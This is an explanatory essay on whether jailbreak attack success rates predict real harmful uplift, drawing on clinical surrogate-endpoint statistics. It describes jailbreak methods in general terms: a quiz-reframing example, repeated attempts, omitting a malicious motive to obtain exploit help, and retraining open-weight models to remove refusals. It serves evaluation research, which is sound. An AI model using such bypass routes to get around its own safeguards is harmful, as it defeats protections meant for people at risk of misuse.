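# Is Jailbreak Success a Valid Surrogate for Real-World Harmful Uplift?

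## Jailbreaks, attack success rates and harmful uplift

A jailbreak is a way of putting a request to an AI model that gets past the model's safeguards. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud or breaking into computer systems, and researchers look for wordings that get an answer anyway. They usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests on which a jailbreak succeeds. Harmful uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the best alternative. Researchers can measure ASR with a script, but measuring uplift requires people, realistic tasks and a comparison group, so readers often take a high ASR as a sign that a model is dangerous.

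### How a jailbreak test works

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from helping with harmful requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set of safeguards for a hypothetical developer. The developer trains the model to refuse. A separate filter, or classifier, screens each incoming request, and another reviews the request and the response together. The developer also runs identity checks on new accounts, bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and pays cash rewards to people who report jailbreaks. Developers also test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training or filters, to find out what help the safeguards are blocking.

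Suppose a library instructs its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot refuses. To get the same fact, the reader then asks for the answer key to a school quiz on the novel, and the chatbot writes one that names a character as the murderer. The quiz wording is a jailbreak, and the chatbot's answering instead of refusing is a bypass. It is a bypass even if the answer is worthless, for example because the chatbot named the wrong character.

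A jailbreak test repeats this over a list of harmful requests. Someone or something then has to decide which responses count as successes, and researchers call this the judge. It can be a person, a simple text-matching rule or another language model, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain. The crudest rule counts a response as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals ("I'm sorry", for instance), which means that a wrong or irrelevant answer passes. Judges can disagree widely about the same attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out the usual calculation, which in words is:

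ASR = (requests with at least one response that the judge accepts) ÷ (all requests tested)

The attack success rate counts a request as a success if any attempt at it works, so more attempts raise the rate. If each attempt on a request independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, even though the jailbreak is no better. The higher figure may be right for a patient attacker, who can also ask 90 times, but not for a casual user. Attackers with a long project would most want a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many requests, because they would not have to find a new one for each question.

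### Uplift and its baseline

In the library example, the novel is on the shelf, and anyone can turn to the last page. Even if the jailbreak worked every time, for an ASR of 100%, it would only save the reader a walk. Uplift is the difference between what someone can do with the model and what they can do without it, and ASR doesn't measure the latter.

For a harmful task, the alternative to a jailbroken model might be an internet search, a textbook, or a model that another developer has released without safeguards. The measured uplift depends heavily on which alternative is used for comparison. Suppose an attacker would succeed 2% of the time with a textbook, 5% with a freely available unguarded model, and 6% with the jailbroken model (the figures are invented). The jailbroken model adds four percentage points over the textbook but only one over the unguarded model, which is the attacker's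 best alternative.

Companies have written baselines into policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a threshold for biological and chemical threats at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with only basic training, relative to the tools available in 2021. A model that offers minimal advantage over search engines or public information falls in the lowest tier. A 2021 baseline is roughly suited to measuring what modern AI as a whole has added. It is much less suited to measuring what one more model or jailbreak adds when attackers already have other models.

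A moving baseline can hide rising risk. If every developer measured its model only against the least careful competitor, each would find little uplift even as the total risk grew. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, since such a release could raise the baseline risk. One condition is that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's.

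In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer to define uplift as a ratio, performance with the model divided by performance without it, rather than as a difference. A ratio has no units, which makes it easier to compare across tasks. But a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5, even though the first is 0.4 percentage points and the second is 40, which is a large difference when judging danger. The ratio also has no finite value when the unaided attacker has no chance of success, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning sign of a new capability. Under either definition, their criticism of current practice holds. They point out that red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, tend to end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely include what a motivated person could do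 with ordinary tools.

### From bypass to harm

Even before the subtraction, several steps separate a bypass from harm. In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) divide the path into four stages: the jailbreak gets past the safeguards, the model provides useful information, the user acts on it, and harm results. They argue that existing automated metrics treat a useful answer as if it led straight to harm, ignoring the money, skill and equipment the user still needs. The path can be divided slightly more finely into five links. The probabilities below are made up for illustration, and each is conditional on all the earlier links having held.

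| Link | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The answer is correct and specific enough to use | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The attacker recognises it as correct and understands it | 0.50 | 0.225 |
| The attacker carries it out | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| The attempt gets past the remaining barriers | 0.20 | 0.009 |

So a bypass rate of 90% goes together with a chance of harm just under 1%.

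Correctness is a separate link because a model can produce text that sounds criminal without having knowledge of how the crime works. *Confusion is the Final Barrier* (Yan, Sun and colleagues) examines whether jailbroken models have this knowledge or only imitate toxic language. It raises the possibility that many recorded successes are cases where the jailbroken model fabricates an answer and the judging model accepts it. The jailbreak may also make the model less accurate, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax.

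An attacker has to judge whether the model's answer is correct. People who can do this probably need less help to begin with, while novices, who have the most to gain, may follow a bad answer for weeks. Carrying out a plan also takes money, materials, practice and nerve. The remaining barriers are independent of the AI company, such as suppliers who check their customers, software updates and the police.

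The bypass rate still matters. If the other four links stay fixed, cutting it from 90% to 9% cuts the chance of harm by the same factor of ten, and cutting it to zero reduces the chance of harm to zero. But the other links may differ between the things being compared. Suppose one jailbreak gets an answer 90% of the time but only 20% of its answers are correct, while another gets an answer 50% of the time and 80% of those are correct. With the last three links as in the table, the chance of harm is 0.36% for the first jailbreak and 0.8% for the second, so ranking them by bypass rate would put them in the wrong order.

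The single product also hides differences between users and links that rise together. Experts and novices would have different numbers in the lower rows, and a capable model that explains its answers and helps when something goes wrong raises several links at once. Chen and colleagues define expected harm as severity multiplied by the likelihood that the user can carry the harm out, so even a 0.9% chance can matter when the outcome would be catastrophic. Not all of the 0.9% is uplift, however. Among 1,000 such attackers, about nine would succeed, and if six of them would have succeeded with other sources, the model accounts for three.

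The table also assumes that a person does the work, which is becoming less true of attacks on computers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, with suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without anyone directing it along the way. An attacker who got past such a model's safeguards would need to understand and do much less. Setting those two links to 1 in the table raises the chance of harm from 0.9% to 9%. How likely a bypass is to lead to harm therefore depends on the model and the task.

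### Text that injures and text that helps

Some text harms people when they read it. If a model writes a harassing message and the user sends it, the victim is harmed on reading it, and nobody has to follow instructions or obtain materials. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models draws a related distinction between harm the model causes directly and harm that occurs through someone else's free actions. It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a student who later breaks into a house. The two distinctions don't match exactly, since a user still has to send the harassing message. But the factors Anthropic lists for Claude to weigh include the probability that an action leads to harm, which corresponds to the chain, and how much difference an answer makes if the information is freely available, which corresponds to the baseline.

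When the text itself does the harm, as with abuse, a carefully measured attack success rate (ASR) comes close to measuring what people care about. There is still some question of how much harm the model adds, because people can write abuse without help and a model may mainly increase the volume. Fraudulent emails and fake news stories are an intermediate case, since the model supplies a finished product but a victim still has to believe it. When the text only helps someone cause harm, as with instructions for a difficult and dangerous task, every step between the answer and the harm still has to succeed. One can doubt whether ASR is a good surrogate for harm from these requests.

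The mix of requests in a test therefore matters, and it may not match the mix in real use. Chen and colleagues used a language model, with human checks, to rate how hard harmful requests would be to act on, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). Harmful requests in two large collections of real chatbot conversations averaged 1.35 and 1.13, while the average in four standard test sets was about one and a half times as high. This suggests that requests needing much more work after the bypass are more common in the standard tests than in ordinary misuse, although how easy a request is to act on is not quite the same as whether the text itself is the harm.

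### Four decisions that use attack success rates

Researchers use ASRs to rank attacks, and those who invent a jailbreak typically report that it succeeds more often than earlier ones. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a new method with an ASR of 65% and an old one with an ASR of 40% on the same model. These figures show that the judge accepted a larger share of the new method's results, but the claim that the new method is better in general needs separate support. Developers also use ASRs to judge defences. They add a filter, run the same attacks again and treat a fall in the rate as the filter's benefit.

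Comparing models works in much the same way. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents an industry benchmark that uses the same criteria to score a system on an ordinary safety test and then under a standard set of jailbreaks. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every answer counts as a success for the attacker, the ASR fell from 41% to 8.5%.

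The Astra figures also contributed to a release decision, the use with the most at stake. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It then concluded that the safeguards were sufficient and released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed greater robustness to jailbreaks among the most important things to know about the launch's safety. A refusal rate on a set of test requests was part of the case that a model with critical hacking ability was safe to release, alongside monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

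Governments make such decisions too, without an agreed way to weigh a jailbreak. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the US government ordered restrictions on it within days, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic later said the episode had shown there was no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began work on a severity score with four parts: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how broad the gain is, how easily an attacker can turn it into a weapon, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover. In one example described by SecurityBrief UK, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated in the top band. In another, the bypass gives an attacker little that is new because the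 material is in common tutorials, but a plain ASR would count a success in either example equally.

The attack success rate (ASR) is enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a filter has holes. Somebody deciding whether to release or restrict a model also needs to know how much those holes help an attacker, and Nguyen and colleagues note that earlier work on scoring does not establish that automated scores measure realised harm. Medicine has long used similar substitutes, called surrogate endpoints, which are quick or cheap measurements used in place of the outcome that matters. For jailbreaks, the question is whether a difference in ASR between two attacks, defences or models predicts a difference in harmful uplift.

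## How medicine tests a surrogate endpoint

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) associates these irregular rhythms, or arrhythmias, with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them. No trial had yet tested whether the drugs prevented deaths.

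Before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, doctors knew that extra heartbeats were a risk factor for sudden death, but not whether treating them lowered the risk (*Preliminary report*, 1989). To find out, the investigators recruited heart attack survivors with mild symptoms or none, and randomised only those whose extra beats a drug could suppress. By the surrogate measure, the treatment therefore worked for every patient in the comparison.

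The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Sudden deaths, which the drugs should have prevented, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Later results from the trial showed a higher risk of death with moricizine too.

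Counting extra heartbeats worked well for identifying patients in danger but very badly for predicting how the drugs would affect them. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), an entry in a glossary from two US health agencies, uses the trial to show that a correlation between surrogate and outcome across individuals is necessary but not enough for the surrogate to replace the outcome in a trial.

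### Prentice's criteria

In the year of the preliminary report, the statistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate only if a test for whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test for whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. Let Z stand for the treatment a patient receives, S for the surrogate and T for the true endpoint, and let f(S | Z) be the distribution of the surrogate among patients on a given treatment. The definition is then:

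f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T)

In words, the treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged exactly when it leaves the true endpoint unchanged. Checking this directly would take many trials that measured both, so Prentice also gave criteria that researchers can examine in a single data set. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, write them as four conditions:

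| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f(S \| Z) ≠ f(S) | The treatment changes the surrogate |
| f(T \| Z) ≠ f(T) | The treatment changes the true endpoint |
| f(T \| S) ≠ f(T) | The surrogate carries information about the true endpoint |
| f(T \| S, Z) = f(T \| S) | Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no difference to the true endpoint |

The last condition does most of the work. The outcome in a treatment group is an average over the surrogate values of the patients in it:

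f(T | Z) = ∫ f(T | S, Z) f(S | Z) dS

If the last condition holds, Z drops out of the first term inside the integral. If the treatment also doesn't change the surrogate, Z drops out of the second term. The integral is then ∫ f(T | S) f(S) dS, which equals f(T). So a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate can't change the true endpoint, because every effect on the true endpoint has to pass through the surrogate.

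For the heart drugs, this would mean that a patient on flecainide faced the same risk of death as a patient on placebo with equally few extra beats. If that were true and fewer extra beats meant lower risk, the drug group, which had fewer extra beats, would have had fewer deaths than the placebo group, but it had more.

Prentice's own example shows how hard the condition is to meet, even in theory. Suppose researchers judge breast cancer screening by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. Women without such a diagnosis must have the same risk of dying of breast cancer whether or not they were screened, so "advanced" has to be defined broadly enough to include nearly all the dangerous tumours. Among women with the diagnosis, the risk must also be the same for screened and unscreened women. That calls for a narrow definition, because a broad one would include both early and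 late tumours, and screening would change their proportions.

No finite trial can prove the last condition, because it requires a difference to be zero. If researchers adjust for the surrogate and find no significant remaining effect of treatment, the surrogate may have captured the whole effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect the rest. The second condition requires a significant effect of treatment on the true outcome, but researchers who have already established that effect don't need a surrogate to find it. Buyse and colleagues tested whether the time until cancer progressed could stand in for survival in two large ovarian cancer trials. The effect of treatment on survival had a p-value of 0.079, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the surrogate failed the second condition.

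Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate endpoints. He pointed to a large prevention trial in which the treated group improved on blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but deaths from heart disease did not fall as expected.

### The proportion of the effect explained

If nobody can show that a surrogate captures the whole effect, one can at least try to estimate how much it captures. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed the proportion explained:

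PE = 1 − βₛ / β

Here β is the effect of treatment on the true endpoint, and βₛ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. If adjustment removes the effect entirely, PE is 1.

They tried it on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men. The drug lowered the log odds of a heart attack or death from heart disease by 0.261. After adjustment for cholesterol level at one year, the reduction was 0.131, so cholesterol explained about half of the benefit. The 95% confidence interval for that share ran from 7% to 591%.

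The interval is so wide because PE has β in the denominator, and here β was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues calculate that a reasonably precise estimate needs an effect at least four times its standard error, which long-term prevention trials seldom produce. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) reports a PE of 45%, with an interval from −30% to 435%, for a trial of interferon in an eye disease. The paper calculates that the same results in ten times as many patients would have narrowed the interval to 22%–75%.

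More patients would not cure the other defect, which is that PE isn't really a proportion. In the ovarian cancer trials it came to 134%, because adjusting for the surrogate reversed the direction of the treatment effect. Buyse and Molenberghs trace the trouble to two quantities that PE mixes together. For standardised, normally distributed endpoints,

PE = ρ × α / β

where ρ is the correlation between surrogate and true endpoint among patients on the same treatment, and α is the effect of treatment on the surrogate. Suppose the correlation is perfect, and the treatment moves the surrogate twice as far as it moves the true endpoint. PE is then 200%, although the surrogate is an excellent guide once one knows to halve it. Buyse and Molenberghs suggested reporting the two parts separately, as the correlation ρ and the relative effect β/α.

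### Two levels of association

A relative effect from one trial is a single data point, so it can't show whether the next treatment will have the same ratio. Two years later, Buyse and colleagues extended the method to sets of trials, which let them measure two associations.

The individual-level association describes how closely the surrogate and the true endpoint agree from patient to patient, after allowing for treatment and trial. The trial-level association describes how well the effect of a treatment on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint. For the second, each trial contributes one pair of numbers: its effect on the surrogate, a, and its effect on the true endpoint, b. In the simplest version,

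R²(trial) = cov(a, b)² / (var(a) × var(b))

which is the squared correlation between the two columns of effects. A value of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate fixes the effect on the true endpoint exactly. A value of 0 means that knowing the first does nothing to improve a straight-line prediction of the second. For jailbreaks, the counterpart of a trial would be a comparison that measured both ASR and uplift.

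A surrogate can do well on one level and badly on the other. Suppose four trials each compare a different drug with placebo, and the surrogate is whether a marker of disease clears from the patient's blood. On placebo the marker clears in 40% of patients. Of those, 90% survive, compared with 30% of the others, so 54% survive overall. The figures for the four drugs are invented:

| Drug | Marker clears | Survival if it clears | Survival if not | Overall survival | Gain in clearing, in points | Gain in survival, in points |
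|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% | +10 | +6 |
| B | 60% | 76% | 16% | 52% | +20 | −2 |
| C | 70% | 76% | 16% | 58% | +30 | +4 |
| D | 80% | 70% | 10% | 58% | +40 | +4 |

In every group, patients whose marker clears are 60 percentage points more likely to survive, so the marker helps a doctor predict how a particular patient will fare, but it doesn't help a regulator compare the drugs. The correlation between the last two columns is exactly zero, and the best straight-line prediction is a three-point gain in survival for every drug, whatever it does to the marker. This is because drugs B, C and D have side effects that kill some patients whether or not the marker clears. Only drug A satisfies Prentice's last condition.

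Tumour shrinkage in advanced colorectal cancer is a similar case. In *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008) recount that patients whose tumours shrank lived significantly longer, and that treatments had highly significant effects on shrinkage. Across trials, though, the treatments' effects on shrinkage correlated very poorly with their effects on survival.

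Both associations were strong in the ovarian cancer data, where the individual-level R² was 0.89 and the trial-level R² was 0.94. The trial-level figure comes from only four trials, so the researchers treated each hospital in the two larger ones as a separate trial to get enough data points. In the eye disease trial, where they also compared hospitals, the figures were 0.48 and 0.69. They judged these too low, even though the surrogate was the same measurement, sharpness of vision, taken at six months instead of twelve.

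*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) introduced a measure of how large an effect on the surrogate must be to predict a benefit, which even a high R² doesn't show. Researchers plot each trial's effect on the true endpoint against its effect on the surrogate, fit a line, and draw 95% prediction limits around it to show where a new trial's result would probably fall. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate at which those limits exclude "no effect" on the true endpoint.

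The 2008 study covered 10,255 patients in ten trials of treatments for early colorectal cancer. It used disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival. The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.93, where the hazard ratio is the rate of recurrence or death on the new treatment divided by the rate on the standard one. A treatment that cut the rate by 5% would miss this threshold, even if the 5% were known exactly. Since a trial only estimates its hazard ratio, the researchers advise that the whole confidence interval should lie below 0.93.

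### How surrogates fail

Fleming and DeMets classify surrogate failures by how the surrogate relates to the route from disease to outcome. A surrogate can fail because it isn't on that route. For example, about 30% of men over 50 have a prostate cancer that causes no symptoms, and fewer than 3% develop a fatal one. A drug that prevented only the harmless cancers would reduce the number of positive biopsies without preventing any deaths.

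The disease may also do its damage by several routes, of which the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate. Patients then benefit less than the change in the surrogate suggests. Conversely, if a treatment works by a route that bypasses the surrogate, a trial relying on the surrogate would miss a real benefit.

In the fourth kind of failure, which Fleming and DeMets consider the most important, the treatment has an unintended effect unrelated to the disease. They describe an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. Quinidine, a heart drug, kept 50% of patients in a normal rhythm for a year, compared with 25% of those who did not take it, but it also raised mortality from 0.8% to 2.9%.

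A surrogate can mislead even when it lies on the only causal pathway from disease to outcome. Noisy measurement can hide a real effect, and a change in the surrogate may be too small or too brief to matter to the patient. Fleming and DeMets admit that their explanations of particular cases are speculative, because nobody fully understood the biology even in hindsight. They also chose mostly cases where the surrogate failed, so their review shows that plausible surrogates can be badly misleading but not how often they are.

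The worst way a surrogate can fail is what statisticians call the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse. The heart drugs are the standard example. Tyler VanderWeele showed in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (2013) that the paradox requires at least one of three conditions.

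A surrogate can mislead when a treatment causes direct harm that bypasses the surrogate and outweighs the benefit gained through it, as with drug B in the table. It can also mislead because of confounding, where something else influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Fitness, for example, helps patients walk faster and live longer, but a programme that pushed frail patients to walk faster might raise the average speed and cause fatal falls.

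The third condition is harder to spot. The treatment may improve the surrogate on average while worsening it for the patients to whom it matters most. Suppose a marker has three levels, scored 0, 1 and 2, and survival depends only on the level. In two groups of 100 patients (again invented):

| Marker level | Chance of survival | Untreated patients | Treated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10 | 25 |
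| 1 | 70% | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 80% | 30 | 55 |

The average level rises from 1.2 to 1.3, but the number of survivors falls from 68 to 63. This happens because moving from level 1 to level 2 improves a patient's chance of survival only slightly, while dropping from level 1 to level 0 reduces it sharply. The treatment affects survival only through the surrogate, so Prentice's last condition holds. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed a milder case of the same kind, in which the treatment shifts patients from the middle level to both extremes without changing the overall outcome. They use it to show that a surrogate that meets Prentice's criteria is guaranteed to meet his definition only if it has just two possible values.

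### What regulators accept, and for which treatments

Regulators use surrogates all the time in spite of these problems. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* states that the agency approved 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate. It distinguishes three grades of evidence:

| Grade | Evidence | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Researchers are still evaluating whether it predicts benefit | None yet as a substitute for benefit |
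| Reasonably likely | A strong case from biology or population studies, but too little clinical data | Can support accelerated approval for serious diseases |
| Validated | A clear mechanism and strong clinical data that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit | Can support ordinary approval |

Accelerated approval lets patients have a drug while researchers collect more data on whether the surrogate predicted the benefit. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists the removal of amyloid plaques from the brain in Alzheimer's disease as a surrogate for accelerated approval. If confirmatory trials don't show the expected benefit, the FDA stops accepting the surrogate for that use and leaves it out of the table.

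Validation usually takes several randomised trials, but the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group allows exceptions when the marker is directly on the disease pathway or is the disease itself. In hepatitis C, doctors regard a patient as cured if the virus remains undetectable after treatment ends. Regulators accept undetectable virus twelve weeks after treatment as a validated surrogate, based on many observational studies.

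A surrogate's grade applies only to a particular use. The FDA's table lists the disease, the patients and the way the drug works for each surrogate. The agency warns against assuming that a surrogate accepted in one setting will be appropriate in another. For example, bone density is acceptable for testing certain osteoporosis drugs in men, but only after the drug has been shown to prevent spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. Prentice had built the same restriction into his definition. He noted that how much people smoke might be an adequate surrogate for lung cancer when comparing education programmes, but would be useless when comparing drugs meant to prevent the disease.

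A surrogate can become accepted for more kinds of treatment if it keeps working across them. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets thought blood pressure was a reliable surrogate for low-dose diuretics but might be misleading for newer drugs, such as calcium channel blockers. The FDA now accepts blood pressure as a surrogate for drugs that treat high blood pressure, whatever their mechanism, and cites many trials of various drugs in which lowering it reduced strokes.

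Progression-free survival is the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies, and its validity as a surrogate can depend heavily on the disease. A 2008 study by Buyse and colleagues covered 3,089 patients in ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer. Progression-free and overall survival had a correlation of 0.82 in individual patients, and treatment effects on the two had a correlation of 0.99. The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.86, and the researchers concluded that the surrogate was acceptable.

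*Evaluation of Tumor Response, Disease Control, Progression-Free Survival, and Time to Progression* (Burzykowski, Buyse and colleagues, 2008) covered 3,953 patients in eleven trials of chemotherapy for metastatic breast cancer. The individual-level correlation was somewhat lower, at 0.69. The trial-level correlation was only 0.48, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to above 1, which is compatible with no relationship or a perfect one. In one trial, patients on paclitaxel had a 69% higher rate of progression or death than those on the older drug, but their death rate was only 8% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. This may be partly because later treatments can dilute the first treatment's effect on survival.

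The contrast is less sharp than the correlations of 0.99 and 0.48 suggest. The colorectal result depends heavily on one trial of 150 patients that found extreme benefits. Without that trial, the correlation falls to 0.74 and the threshold moves from 0.86 to 0.77, so a new drug would have to cut the rate of progression or death by 23% instead of 14%. The breast cancer trials compared treatments that differed little in their effect on survival. That left little variation for any surrogate to predict, so the failure to validate progression-free survival in these trials doesn't show that it is worthless.

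Both studies conclude that a good test needs treatments with a range of effects. Buyse and colleagues ideally want trials of several treatments for the same disease, to check that the relationship doesn't depend on the drug. Their colorectal trials tested conventional chemotherapy, and they recommend rechecking the result for newer antibody drugs, which attack the cancer differently.

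## Applying the surrogate criteria to jailbreak tests

To apply the medical criteria to jailbreak tests, one has to decide who the patient is. The best candidate is an attacker with a harmful task, since it is the attacker who succeeds or fails. The other roles follow from that choice:

| In a drug trial | In a jailbreak comparison |
|---|---|
| Patient | An attacker with a harmful task |
| Treatment | A new attack, a new safeguard or a new model |
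| Control | The old attack, the model without the safeguard, or the old model |
| Surrogate | Whether the model answers instead of refusing, summarised as the ASR |
| True endpoint | Whether the attacker completes the task, summarised as harmful uplift |

A model's uplift is the attackers' success rate with the model minus their success rate without it. When comparing the uplift of two models, this baseline cancels if both groups of attackers have the same alternatives. Suppose 5% of attackers would succeed without either model, 9% with the old one and 12% with the new one. The uplifts are 4 and 7 points, so the new model adds 3 points, which is the same as 12 minus 9. The baseline may not cancel if the two measurements are far apart in time, because attackers may have found better alternatives in between.

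The analogy with drug research is weakest at the surrogate. Drug researchers measure the surrogate and the outcome in the same patients. A jailbreak test contains requests and responses but no attackers, so researchers can't use it to check whether the people who got answers were the ones who succeeded in causing harm.

Chouldechova and colleagues also compare jailbreak studies with clinical trials, but they ask how well the actual judge's verdicts measure those of an ideal judge, which applies the intended definition of success without error. Even the ideal judge evaluates only responses, so a test could meet all their conditions and count forbidden answers perfectly, and the count would still be a surrogate for what attackers achieve. Their conditions are still needed, because a badly measured surrogate is even less likely to predict what attackers achieve. They find that mismatched comparisons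 are common in jailbreak studies, like comparing three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one.

The validity of ASR has to be checked separately for attacks, safeguards and models, just as a medical surrogate has to be checked separately for different kinds of treatment. A new attack leaves the model and the attacker's skills unchanged, but it may produce better or worse answers. A new safeguard changes which requests get through and may send attackers elsewhere. A new model can change both how often attackers get answers and how useful those answers are, so there are more ways for ASR to be a poor surrogate. Showing that ASR is good enough for comparing two versions of a filter would give little reason to trust it for comparing two models.

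### Prentice's criteria, one at a time

**The treatment changes the surrogate.** Most jailbreaks easily meet this criterion. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), models gave unsafe answers to 1.56% of plain requests about violent crime, and jailbreaks raised that rate by about 15 percentage points. For indiscriminate weapons, the rate rose by about 14 points from 3.65%. Sexual content was the exception, as the rate fell from 20.31% to 17.67% under jailbreaks.

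Safeguards can fail this criterion and still be useful. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. A model treated this way may answer as readily as before but with less skill, and a test that only counts answers would show no benefit. Fleming and DeMets warned of the same problem with drugs that work in ways the surrogate doesn't measure.

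**The treatment changes the true endpoint.** Checking this requires a trial in which people attempt tasks, and the trial usually has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 6% at the 5% significance level, it needs about 8,000 people per group, compared with about 35 for a rise from 5% to 30%. Trials of a realistic size can therefore detect large effects on uplift but will miss small ones.

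**The surrogate carries information about the true endpoint.** This criterion requires that attackers who get answers succeed more often than attackers who meet refusals. They probably do on average, but partly because experienced attackers are likely to be better both at getting past safeguards and at carrying out attacks. That would produce a correlation even if the answers were worthless. Answers obtained by a jailbreak may also contain less relevant detail. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), the best public jailbreak tended to reduce the amount of relevant detail in the model's responses to malicious hacking requests (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

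**Among attackers with the same surrogate value, the treatment does not affect the outcome.** As in medicine, this is the hardest condition to meet. The treatment must affect attackers only through the bypass, and a bypass must help them equally under both treatments. Attackers can also gain from requests the model never refuses, from open-weight models without working safeguards, and from the internet. The condition fails if the treatment changes how many attackers use these sources or how much they gain from them.

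### Help that needs no bypass

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 hacking requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of ten other tasks, which involved building working exploits for known software flaws but had no openly malicious framing. Judged only on the malicious requests, the model would look fairly well protected, although an attacker could get substantial help just by leaving out the motive.

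A stricter filter can't easily close this gap, because security professionals make many of the same requests for legitimate work. If a new model is better at these tasks than its predecessor, it can give attackers more help while its ASR stays the same or falls.

Attackers can avoid the safeguards on open-weight models altogether. Developers train many of these models to refuse, but users can remove the refusals with further training. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

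The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3, 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a general capability score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag seems to be longer for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of the July range. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the open-weight model had matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither completed AISI's hardest network.

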